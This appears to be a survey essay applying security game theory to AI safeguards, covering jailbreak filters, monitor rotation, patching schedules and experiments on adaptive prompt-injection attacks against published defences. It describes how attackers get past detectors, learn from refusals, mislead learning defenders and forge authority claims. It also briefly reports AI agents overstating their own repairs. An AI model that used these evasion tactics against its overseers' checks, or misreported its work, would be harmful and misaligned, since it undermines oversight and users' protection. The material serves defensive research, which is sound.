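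Airport checkpoints meet the condition because each covers a single target, but air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. A marshal could travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would then have to be willing not to intervene in a hijacking. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. The Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games when resources had to cover two or three targets together and the attacker hit one. It failed much more often when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once.

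That second case looks more like AI misuse, since one person can open several accounts and many people can attack on the same day. In one of their examples, a single guard protects three targets from an attacker who hits two. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked, or 10 if the guard is there. For an attack on either of the others, the defender loses 3, or nothing if the guard is there. The attacker likes the first target best when nobody guards it. If the attacker is watching, the guard should spend two-thirds of its time there, which steers both attacks to the other targets and limits the defender's loss to 5. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding the first target deters nobody and reduces the loss by only 1, so the guard should divide its time between the other two. The defender then loses 12.5.

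Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what a defender should do when it is unsure whether it is being observed, and suggest explicitly modelling the chance that it is. In this example, guarding the first target when nobody is watching raises the loss from 12.5 to 12.83, if the attacker behaves as it would in the unobserved game. Failing to guard it when somebody is watching forgoes a 7.5 reduction in the loss. The visible plan is therefore better as long as there is more than about a 4% chance that the attacker will look.

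### Secrecy and openness about the design

The case for secrecy is strongest when the defender knows something that its defences would reveal. Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier, in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium* (2011), modelled defenders with private information and found that secrecy, or even deception, can be better for them than truthful disclosure. Suppose a company hosts ten models and knows that one has a hole it can't close for a week. If it announces extra monitoring of that model, it tells attackers where to look. If it says nothing, an attacker who can try only one model has a 10% chance of picking the right one, although an attacker who can try all ten will still find it.

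Cryptographers have long preferred openness. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands, so that users need to keep only the key secret. After a leak, a key is much easier to replace than a design. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier (2004) goes further, arguing that secrecy usually contributes only a false sense of security. He was responding to the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to keep reports of network outages secret in case they gave terrorists a "virtual road map".

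Claude's text watermark follows Kerckhoffs's principle because its method is public and its key is secret. The principle is harder to apply to a classifier. Its boundary comes from training, so the developer has no short key to swap when attackers have worked out where the boundary lies.

Openness also lets outsiders find a flaw before anyone depends on the design. HAWK was a public candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. Experts had reviewed HAWK publicly for two years without finding the attack, so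 surviving such a review is weaker evidence of security than it may seem.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to work out when computer security experts are right that there is "no security through obscurity" and when the military tradition is right that, as he puts it, "loose lips sink ships". The answer depends largely on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they share what they learn. A hidden alarm in a museum may well catch the first burglar, who then has little chance to warn the next, whereas a mass-market program faces thousands of attackers who can test it at home and post the results.

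A public chatbot resembles the program more than the museum. Attempts take little effort, attackers learn something about the boundary from each refusal, and users trade jailbreaks online. Hiding the design probably delays the first successful attack more than it prevents later ones. That delay can help a developer who can change the safeguard in the meantime, but it is much less useful when the protection is irrevocable. Researchers have directly measured the value of hiding defences against prompt injection, in which text planted in material that a model reads makes it act against its user's wishes.

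Secrecy also slows down people who would report flaws. Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), showed that under idealized assumptions this cancels the benefit of slowing down attackers. Suppose a system fails at a rate of K/t after t hours of testing, and hiding the design makes everyone's searching a tenth as productive. Testers then remove fewer flaws, and the failure rate rises to 10K/t per productive hour of attack. But the attacker now needs ten hours to do one hour's productive work, so the failure rate per hour actually spent is still K/t.

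In practice, the effect of secrecy therefore depends on what breaks the symmetry between attackers and defenders. A developer that pays skilled testers and gives them full access can hide the design from attackers without slowing its own search for flaws. A developer that relies on outsiders to find flaws loses more from secrecy. Amazon researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, which suggests that even a developer with its own testers benefits from outside scrutiny.

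### The price of another try

The number of attempts matters more than most of the refinements above. Suppose a randomized filter blocks each dangerous request with probability 95%, independently of earlier attempts. An attacker who can try 50 times without penalty has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of being blocked every time, and so about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first blocked request ends the attacker's access, the chance of success is 5%.

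Such a strict rule would also shut out many honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of losing access. Closing accounts at the third block instead cuts that chance to about 8% but raises the attacker's chance of success to 14%, which seems a much better compromise.

Both rules assume that an attacker can't come back with a new account. If accounts are free, an attacker who opens 50 of them gets 50 first tries and again has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Success takes 20 accounts on average, so if each costs $10, the attack is worth attempting for anyone who values success at more than $200. The developer can raise the price of an account with identity checks, deposits or waiting periods, but stolen accounts lower it again.

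The assumption of independence also matters. A fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same request, so an attacker who is refused has to reword the request and learn from each refusal. Once a wording works, it works for everyone until the developer blocks it. With the randomized filter, a request that got through once has only a 5% chance of getting through again, so attackers gain little by sharing it.

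### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

A defender who doesn't know what attackers want can try to learn it from how they respond to different schedules. Gan and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this. In their example, one guard protects two targets, and a successful attack on either costs the defender 1. The attacker gains 3 from the first target and 1 from the second. A defender who knows these payoffs guards the first target three-quarters of the time and the second target one-quarter of the time. The attacker is then indifferent between the two, and if it attacks the first, the defender's expected loss is 1/4.

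Suppose the attacker behaves throughout as if the two targets were equally attractive. The defender learns to divide the guard's time evenly, and the attacker hits the first target. The defender's expected loss doubles to 1/2, and the attacker's gain doubles from 3/4 to 3/2. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do best by getting the defender to play its maximin strategy, which does best against the worst possible attacker and which the defender could have worked out without learning anything.

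They propose that the defender commit to a policy for using what it learns. For example, it could always guard the second target 1% less than the learned solution recommends. An attacker pretending to value both targets equally would then have to attack the second one to keep up the pretence, and would gain only about 1/2, compared with 3/4 for being honest. In randomly generated games, policies designed to account for manipulation did significantly better than those that ignored it.

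The model assumes a single patient attacker who keeps up the same pretence indefinitely. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot have no reason to forgo a good attack today so that the developer is misled next month. An organized group might do so, for instance by flooding one channel with clumsy attempts to draw the monitor there.

### Planning for what attackers believe

A defender can also plan around attackers' beliefs and try to influence them. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, an intruder inside a network can reach a critical machine by a short route through B, a short route through C, or a longer route through D and E. The intruder succeeds with probability 0.80 on an unprotected short route and 0.35 on the longer one. The defender can protect one of the four points. Whichever point the defender protects, an intruder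 who sees the choice takes an open short route and succeeds with probability 0.80.

Under the alternative plan, the defender treats the intruder's beliefs as uncertain and picks the placement that works best on average across them. The defender can also plant misleading traces to shape those beliefs. In the example, the intruder's success is 0.60 under this approach, compared with 0.80 under the Stackelberg plan.

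The 0.60 in that comparison is an average over the four possible placements of the protection against an intruder who heads for B. The intruder fails if the protection is at B and otherwise succeeds with probability 0.80. However, a defender who had persuaded the intruder to go through B would protect B and stop it every time. If the intruder saw through the deception, its chance of success would again be 0.80.

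The model also excludes random choices, on the grounds that network administrators need clear decisions and find random ones hard to carry out. This restriction causes most of the Stackelberg plan's poor performance. If the defender told the intruder that a coin toss would decide between B and C, the intruder's best chance of success would be 0.40, on either short route, compared with 0.35 on the long one. The defender would need to hide only the result of the toss.

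## Models of repeated updating

Secrecy can give a defender time to change its safeguard, and several models describe what the defender gains by updating it. These models don't apply to protections that the defender can no longer change, such as alterations to photographs that other people have already scraped.

### Taking back control

In the simplest model, *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take full control of it at any moment and keeps it until the other player moves. A player can find out who controls the resource only by moving. Each player tries to maximize the time it holds the resource, minus a fixed amount for each move it makes.

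Suppose the resource is a company's classifier. The company moves by replacing it, which makes every known jailbreak useless, and the attacker moves by finding a new jailbreak. Replacing the classifier is as bad for the company as losing control for one day. The attacker needs four days of control to break even on a new jailbreak.

If the company replaces the classifier every 10 days, an attacker who knows the interval but not the dates does best by introducing a new jailbreak about every nine days. The company then has control 45% of the time. If it replaces the classifier more often than every eight days, the attacker gives up, because a new jailbreak will last less than four days on average, too short a time to justify the effort.

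Van Dijk and colleagues proved that fixed intervals beat random ones of the same average length against an attacker who keeps to a given pace and learns nothing from its own moves. Random intervals are sometimes long, which leaves the attacker in control for a long time, and sometimes so short that the company wastes a replacement.

But suppose that each time the attacker moves, it learns when the company last made a replacement. It soon works out the company's schedule and can move just after every replacement, which leaves the company with almost no control. The company can prevent this by making a replacement equally likely at every moment, so that the date of the last one doesn't help predict the next. The attacker then does best to move about every 14 days.

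| Company's timing (every 10 days on average) | Company's share of control if the attacker learns no dates | Share if the attacker learns the last date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 45% | Almost 0% |
| Random | 46% | 46% |

(Random timing does slightly better even in the middle column because the attacker responds to it by moving less often.)

The company can do better than completely random timing by waiting a fixed time after each replacement and then a further random time. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, this strategy raised the defender's net benefit, meaning its share of control minus the cost of its moves, by 15% to 140%. With the costs in this example, the company would wait 4.8 days and then a random time averaging 2.2 days. Its net benefit would rise from 0.75 to 0.86, and the attacker would still give up.

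The relative cost of moves matters more than their timing. If a new jailbreak cost the attacker only as much as a replacement costs the company, the same kind of schedule would give the company a net benefit of just 0.16. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to lower the cost of resets, for example by running servers as virtual machines that they can rebuild from a clean copy.

Their point about passwords is a problem for AI developers because a jailbreaker notices when a prompt stops working, just as a thief can learn whether a password has been reset by trying to log in. If the attacker in the example could find a new jailbreak at once, it would do so after every replacement, as long as replacements averaged more than four days apart. The company would then have almost no control, however randomly it timed the replacements. Updating less often than that helps only if the attacker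 needs time to find the next jailbreak.

### Moving between configurations

Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time*, an online game based partly on FlipIt, includes such a delay. It illustrates moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that attackers' knowledge of it goes out of date. The defender must decide both where and when to move.

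Moving the monitor often can be expensive. In the two-channel game, a company that chooses the monitor's position at random each day, independently of the day before, with probabilities 5/7 and 2/7, has to move it on about 41% of days. If each move costs more than 2.8, the company would do better to leave the monitor on channel A and accept the loss of 4. It could save money by making the monitor more likely to stay where it was the day before, but an attacker who knew yesterday's position could then guess today's more accurately.

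*Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) analyses this tradeoff. The defender commits to a rule that gives, for each configuration, the probabilities of moving to each of the others and the length of the next stay. Each switch causes the defender a loss that depends on the old and new configurations. The attacker knows the rule, the previous configuration and when the current stay will end, but not the current configuration. It picks an attack method, which takes a random amount of time to work and may not work on the current configuration. If the attack succeeds, the attacker collects a benefit until the stay ends. The defender wants to minimize its average loss per unit of time from attacks and switches.

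The model is called a Markov Stackelberg game because the defender leads and its next move depends only on the current configuration. Li and colleagues tested it using data on real software flaws and a web application that could use either of two programming languages and either of two databases. Keeping the same configuration cost 2, for routine updates, and switching cost between 4 and 12. In one case, switching directly cost 12 but going through a third configuration cost 11 in total (4, then 7), so under the best rule the defender sometimes took the longer route.

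Li and colleagues' rule gave the defender lower losses than choosing configurations uniformly at random, and lower losses than using the same probabilities whatever the current configuration. As they raised the penalty for switching, the best time to stay in a configuration quickly rose to the longest the simulation allowed. When the penalty was high, the defender did best by staying in one configuration permanently.

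A defender that moves constantly is still a leader, because it has committed to a rule for moving. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) justifies the leader-follower model on the grounds that defenders seldom update their strategies after deployment. An attacker who works out the rule can plan around it until the defender changes it.

Rotation also works only if the configurations have different weaknesses. If a developer rotates among three classifiers and the same jailbreak gets past all of them, the developer goes to the trouble of switching and gains nothing. Since rotation doesn't fix any vulnerabilities, an attacker can wait until a vulnerable configuration is back in use.

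### Closing holes one at a time

A defender that repairs its safeguard can hope for lasting progress. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. Majumdar and Chavan reply that real defenders change their guardrails. They divide time into rounds of testing and repair, call an attack open if it still works, and make three assumptions:

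- In every round, testing has at least some minimum chance e of finding any given open attack.
- The defender repairs every attack it finds by the next round.
- Later updates never undo earlier repairs.

Under these assumptions, an open attack stays open through one round with probability at most 1 − e, and through t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)^t. If there are N attacks, the probability that at least one is still open after t rounds is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and so at most N(1 − e)^t. This bound approaches zero as t grows, so the defender is certain to close every attack eventually.

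With 1,000 attacks and a 1% minimum chance of discovery, the bound falls below 1% after 1,146 rounds. With a million attacks and the same minimum chance, it takes 1,833 rounds. With 1,000 attacks and a 0.1% minimum chance, it takes about 11,500 rounds. The bound therefore depends much more on how hard the most obscure attack is to find than on how many attacks there are.

The guarantee is weaker when the set of attacks keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of models that accept longer and longer inputs, which allow attacks that wouldn't have fitted before. They prove that the defender still closes each attack eventually, but may never have all of them closed at once. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each round and testing finds each open attack with probability 1% per round. An attack then stays open for 100 rounds on average, so in the long run an attacker, who needs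 only one, has about 100 to choose from at any time.

Repairs that stop more than the one attack testing found can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed to close every attack. Suppose there are 1,000 open attacks and each round tests one at random, including those already fixed. If each repair stops only the attack that was found, closing them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average. Half are closed after about 693 rounds, but the last one alone takes an average of 1,000 because nearly every round tests an attack that has already been fixed.

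If the 1,000 attacks form 10 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the average falls to about 29 rounds. Even if only one repair attempt in three succeeds, the average rises only to about 88 rounds, as long as failed attempts don't damage earlier repairs.

### When repairs fail or nobody reports an attack

Some evidence on whether repairs work comes from ordinary software. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair programs whose flaws had no public fixes. They looked at intervals when the code did not change and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of 524 such intervals (18%), another exploit they tested still worked. Repairs were unfinished in some of these intervals, so the failure rate for completed repairs could be different.

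In 117 further rounds, the defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent could then read the change. The attacker won 115 of them, but that count includes repairs that broke the program as well as those the attacker got past. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In at least one of these, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. The agents also judged their own work poorly. In 9 of 12 cases where they reported a complete repair of a nonpublic flaw, graders gave them less than full marks.

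Later updates can also undo earlier repairs. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a system that automatically patches the software around AI agents. Its patches fixed 57–59% of failing tasks but broke 14–19% of passing ones. These weren't safety repairs, and some of the new failures may have been chance variation between runs, but safety training can have similar side effects. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model for one task may change which requests it refuses elsewhere. *PatchBench* (2026) provides a collection of confirmed jailbreaks for measuring how much patching them damages a model's other behaviour.

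If closed attacks can reopen, even rarely, the defender never finishes. In the example of 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, suppose each closed attack has a 0.1% chance per round of reopening. A repair then lasts 1,000 rounds on average, but the number of open attacks settles at about 91 instead of falling to zero.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of known attacks and harmless requests. The developer would release an updated filter only if it blocked all the attacks and let through all the harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would fail. They built a small version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Passing this test shows that a filter blocks the exact attacks in the collection. To show that it also blocks reworded versions, the developer would need to define the whole family of rewordings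 and argue separately that the filter blocks them.

The assumption about discovery seems the hardest to satisfy. If testing has no chance of finding some attack, e is zero and the bound never shrinks. An attacker with a private jailbreak has good reason not to report it and may use it too rarely for anyone to notice. Mixing testing methods helps because only one of them needs to be able to find each attack. If automated tests can't find an attack but human testers have a 2% chance, using human testers in a quarter of rounds gives a 0.5% chance of finding it per round.

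The developer also has to keep looking for attacks. Majumdar and Chavan show that an attack will still be repaired eventually if the chance of finding it declines over time, as long as the chances across all rounds add up to infinity. If the chance in round t is 1/t, the developer will eventually find the attack. If it is 1/t² from round 2 onwards, there is a 50% chance that the developer never finds it. A company that quickly cuts its testing budget after a successful launch might end up in the second case.

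### Making attacks unprofitable

A defender may not need to close every hole if it can make searching for them unprofitable for the attacker. In Majumdar and Chavan's investment game, the defender chooses how much to spend on discovery and repair, and the attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. If the defender finds a hole first, it closes the hole before any harm occurs; otherwise, the attacker can use the hole until the defender repairs it.

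Let m be the defender's discovery rate and u its repair rate, so that a successful attack lasts 1/u on average. The attacker gains v for each unit of time it can use the hole. Each unit of search effort adds r to the attacker's discovery rate and costs c, paid in advance. With effort a, the attacker finds the hole before the defender does with probability ra/(ra + m).

For a very small effort, this probability is about ra/m, and a win is worth v/u. The first units of effort therefore bring in about vr/(mu) each, and later units bring in less. If the first units don't cover their cost c, no amount of searching is profitable, so the attacker gives up when mu reaches vr/c. Below that threshold, it chooses the effort that maximizes its profit, and the probability of compromise is 1 − √(mu ÷ (vr/c)).

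Suppose the threshold is 10, the discovery rate is 2 and the repair rate is 3. The product is 6, so the probability of compromise is 1 − √0.6, or about 22.5%. Raising either the repair rate to 5 or the discovery rate to 3.33 brings the product to 10 and deters the attack completely. Quick repair can therefore prevent attacks as well as shorten them, because it reduces what the attacker expects to gain from finding a hole.

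Deterrence isn't always worth the cost. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the defender expects to lose 4 if it makes no new investment, and deterring the attacker would cost 3.43. The cheapest plan costs 3.03, including the expected loss. It improves discovery slightly and repair somewhat more, and accepts a one-in-three chance of compromise.

When searching is very cheap for attackers, as it often is for jailbreakers, the defender does best in the simulations by spending nothing extra on discovery and putting all the new money into repair. In the case with the cheapest search, a defender who could invest only in discovery had an expected time under compromise of 0.79 and a total cost of 6.57. Under the best plan, these fell to 0.30 and 4.10. The parameters are illustrative, so a real developer can't use these figures to decide how much to spend.

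### Harm before the repair

In the investment game, the attacker's gain grows steadily for as long as the hole stays open. This assumption fits someone who sells access to a jailbroken model, but not someone who wants a single dangerous answer and can keep it after the repair. If the attacker gets its whole benefit V at the moment of success, the same reasoning shows that it gives up only when the discovery rate reaches Vr/c, regardless of the repair rate.

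The harm an attacker can do before a jailbreak is patched depends partly on how many answers they need and how quickly they can use them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, considers a developer that patches jailbreaks every 24 hours. Someone with a jailbreak that works on any request might get only a few useful answers before the patch, because they would spend most of their time on other parts of the project. This argument is plausible for a long project with many stages, but weaker if the attacker can prepare questions in advance and ask them all in an afternoon.

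A repair can help attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ordinary software. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch ships, attackers can also compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and attack users who haven't updated.

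Giving both sides better AI doesn't help the defender much in this model. When Landolt and colleagues switched both sides from GPT-4o to the far more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. When they gave Mythos Preview only to the defender and left the attacker with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses dropped by more than a quarter. A panel of simulated AI experts estimated each AI model's abilities, so the direction of these results is more credible than their size.

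A developer that hosts its own classifier avoids the nine-week wait and doesn't have to publish the new version, although attackers can still test it with their old prompts.

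## Experiments on fixed language-model safeguards

How much a defender gains by updating a safeguard depends on how quickly attackers get past each version. Researchers can measure this speed by holding a safeguard fixed while attackers work on it. Most of these experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI assistant reads.

In the simplest test, the tester runs a stored list of attacks against the safeguard and counts how many succeed. Other teams can repeat the test exactly, which makes it easy to compare safeguards. But the attackers wrote their attacks without seeing the safeguard, so they have in effect moved first. In an adaptive test, attackers design or tune their attacks against the particular safeguard, as they could after a real launch.

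A safeguard can do very well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose a filter recognizes 99 out of 100 ways of wording a forbidden request, and the list contains one example of each. The attack success rate on the list is 1%, but an attacker who keeps rewording the request will eventually find the wording the filter misses and can then use it every time.

Researchers who study image classifiers had learned this earlier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences against tampered images that had been published at leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single method of attack would have beaten all 13, so they concluded that testers have to tailor the attack to each defence.

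The same problem recurred with language models. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against prompt injection and bypassed all of them, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

### Twelve published defences

A team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations then ran a larger test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

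- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimized to resist jailbreaks.
- Trained defences change the model itself by training it on example attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection.
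- Detectors are separate programs that label text as safe or unsafe. The four in the test were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With full access, an attacker can inspect the model's weights and calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. With partial access, the attacker sees the outputs and the probabilities the model assigned to them. With the least access, the attacker sees only the outputs, as an ordinary customer would. The researchers gave attackers plenty of computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take.

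For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. Some were automated methods that use the system's responses to improve the next attempt. Others came from a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does an ordinary task using simulated email, files or chat, and one of the items it reads contains an injection. The automated search was allowed up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one query got the assistant to carry out the attacker's task, so a rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of queries worked.

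The results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model allow the fairest comparison:

| Defence | Success of stored attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
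| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The prompting defences gave almost no protection. Nasr and colleagues report that stored attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded at least 95% of the time. The 1% figure overstates Spotlighting's protection, though, because it comes from a run in which the underlying model already had MetaSecAlign's training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced the stored attack's success rate. Two automated methods beat RPO in 96% and 98% of cases.

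Training models to resist attacks did little better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo's stored attacks, and the search raised that to 96%. Automated attacks also succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign did slow the search, which needed a median of 37 queries against it, compared with 14 against the model it was built from. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks had failed in the same way. Those classifiers became robust only when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout its training.

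The search got past three of the four detectors in at least 90% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard reduced this to 71%, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without any defence. Data Sentinel failed in every case tested.

The underlying model made a large difference. On GPT-5 Mini, the stored attack never worked, even with no defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly on a test that used only that attack. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. These two defences' results were among the best in the study, but Nasr and colleagues expected a larger search budget to overcome them too.

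As a group, people were still better attackers than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of a program. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

These tests favoured the attacker in several ways that a deployed system might not. The search could make hundreds of attempts and received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. Nobody closed the attacker's account, and no defence changed during an attack. A company could withhold the scores, limit attempts and repair its detector after the first successful attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a limit of ten queries would have prevented at least half of the search's successes. But such a limit is hard to enforce against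 prompt injection, because the attacker can practise on an assistant of their own and send the victim only the version that works.

The contest gives some idea of how much a defence can raise the number of attempts an attacker needs. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it, or roughly one in 9 compared with one in 250. These rates are noisy, however. In another scenario on a different model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard and only 9.3% succeeded with no defence. Contestants also earned more for shorter attacks, so many kept submitting after they had succeeded.

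Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to deploy and still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In their tests, PIGuard and MELON both cut the stored attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero, though both also made the assistant noticeably less useful. If most attackers copy what they find online, a detector that fails against experts could still prevent most attacks.

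### What secrecy added

MELON directly measures what a defender gains by hiding a defence. It runs the assistant twice, the second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the assistant tries the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the document rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The design works best if attackers don't know about the second run.

On Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search succeeded in 100% of scenarios with no defence. With MELON in place, it succeeded in 76% when it had no information about the defence and in 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave it full knowledge of the paper and the implementation. Most of MELON's benefit therefore came from secrecy. When MELON was secret, the search still found successful attacks by trial and error, without learning what the defence was. This fits the view that hiding a design mainly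 delays attackers who can keep trying, though the result covers only one defence on one model.

A defender can also hide the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack four Gemini models, with and without access to that reasoning. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, seeing the reasoning raised its success rate within 150 queries from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself, and from zero to 8% against the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Against two older models, the gain was 2 percentage points.

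Keeping attackers from accessing the model itself may help more. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Attackers who could query GPT-5 directly succeeded, but only about 5% of the time. A developer can't fully block this access, because it has to let customers query the model and some of them are attackers.

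### Learning from refusals

An attacker who can try many times has more chances to succeed and gains information from each failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a benchmark, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference that year, that separates these two advantages. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attacked one another and copies of themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacker controlled part of what the defending model read as it did a task such as reviewing papers or sorting support tickets.

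Each of the 945 contests lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered everything that had happened so far, while the defending model started afresh each round, as a chatbot does when someone opens a new conversation.

| Defending model | Attack success in round 1 | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

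A tester who stopped after one round would have concluded that all three models were nearly immune. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, so the final figures are not upper limits.

In a follow-up on three scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, and none when they could not. Extra attempts alone therefore did not help in these scenarios, unlike in the earlier retry calculation, where attempts were independent and each had a reasonable chance of success.

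Memory helps the defender as well. In another follow-up, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started fresh each round, and 17 of 54 when it could see the earlier rounds. Memory seems a promising safeguard, but an attacker can avoid it by opening a new conversation or account, unless the developer links the new one to the old.

Jain and colleagues also saved the successful input sequences and replayed them. They worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in only 12%. This helps explain why stored lists of attacks give such reassuring results, because many of the attacks on them were written for some other model. Even on the same model, a proven attack can fail on a second use because these models don't always respond to the same input in the same way.

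The averages hid large differences between scenarios. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret password in 30 of 60 contests, but got GPT-5.4 to do so in only 6. A forged claim of authority fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 60 contests and Claude in none. An attacker who can choose the task will choose the one where the model is weakest, so a developer should focus more on a model's worst scenario than on its average.

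### Training against an attacker that adapts

The trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had learned from attacks prepared in advance. In 2026 several groups instead trained models against an attacker that kept looking for new weaknesses.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained an attacking model that earned rewards both for succeeding and for finding new kinds of attack. They then trained the defending model on its successes and taught it to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request. With the full method, called RETA, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. Their comparison of training methods on the small open model Qwen3-4B shows where the improvement came from:

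| Training | Success of stored attacks | Success of one adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| On stored attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| On attacks from the trained attacker | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| Full method, with checks on each action | 2.9% | 7.5% |

This is good evidence that a developer should train against an attacker that adapts, but weaker evidence that RETA would withstand a strong attacker. The adaptive tests used two small models, with 40 cases for each, so 7.5% is three cases. The six attacks had an average success rate of only 32% against the undefended Qwen model, even though He and colleagues had chosen cases in which it was vulnerable. The search that Nasr and colleagues used broke undefended versions of two much larger models every time.

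A low score may just mean that the attack didn't work. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another trained defence, ran an adaptive attack against several models. Against most of them, the attack never got the partial successes it needed to improve. The paper left those runs out of its results, explaining that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Other developers would do well to do the same.

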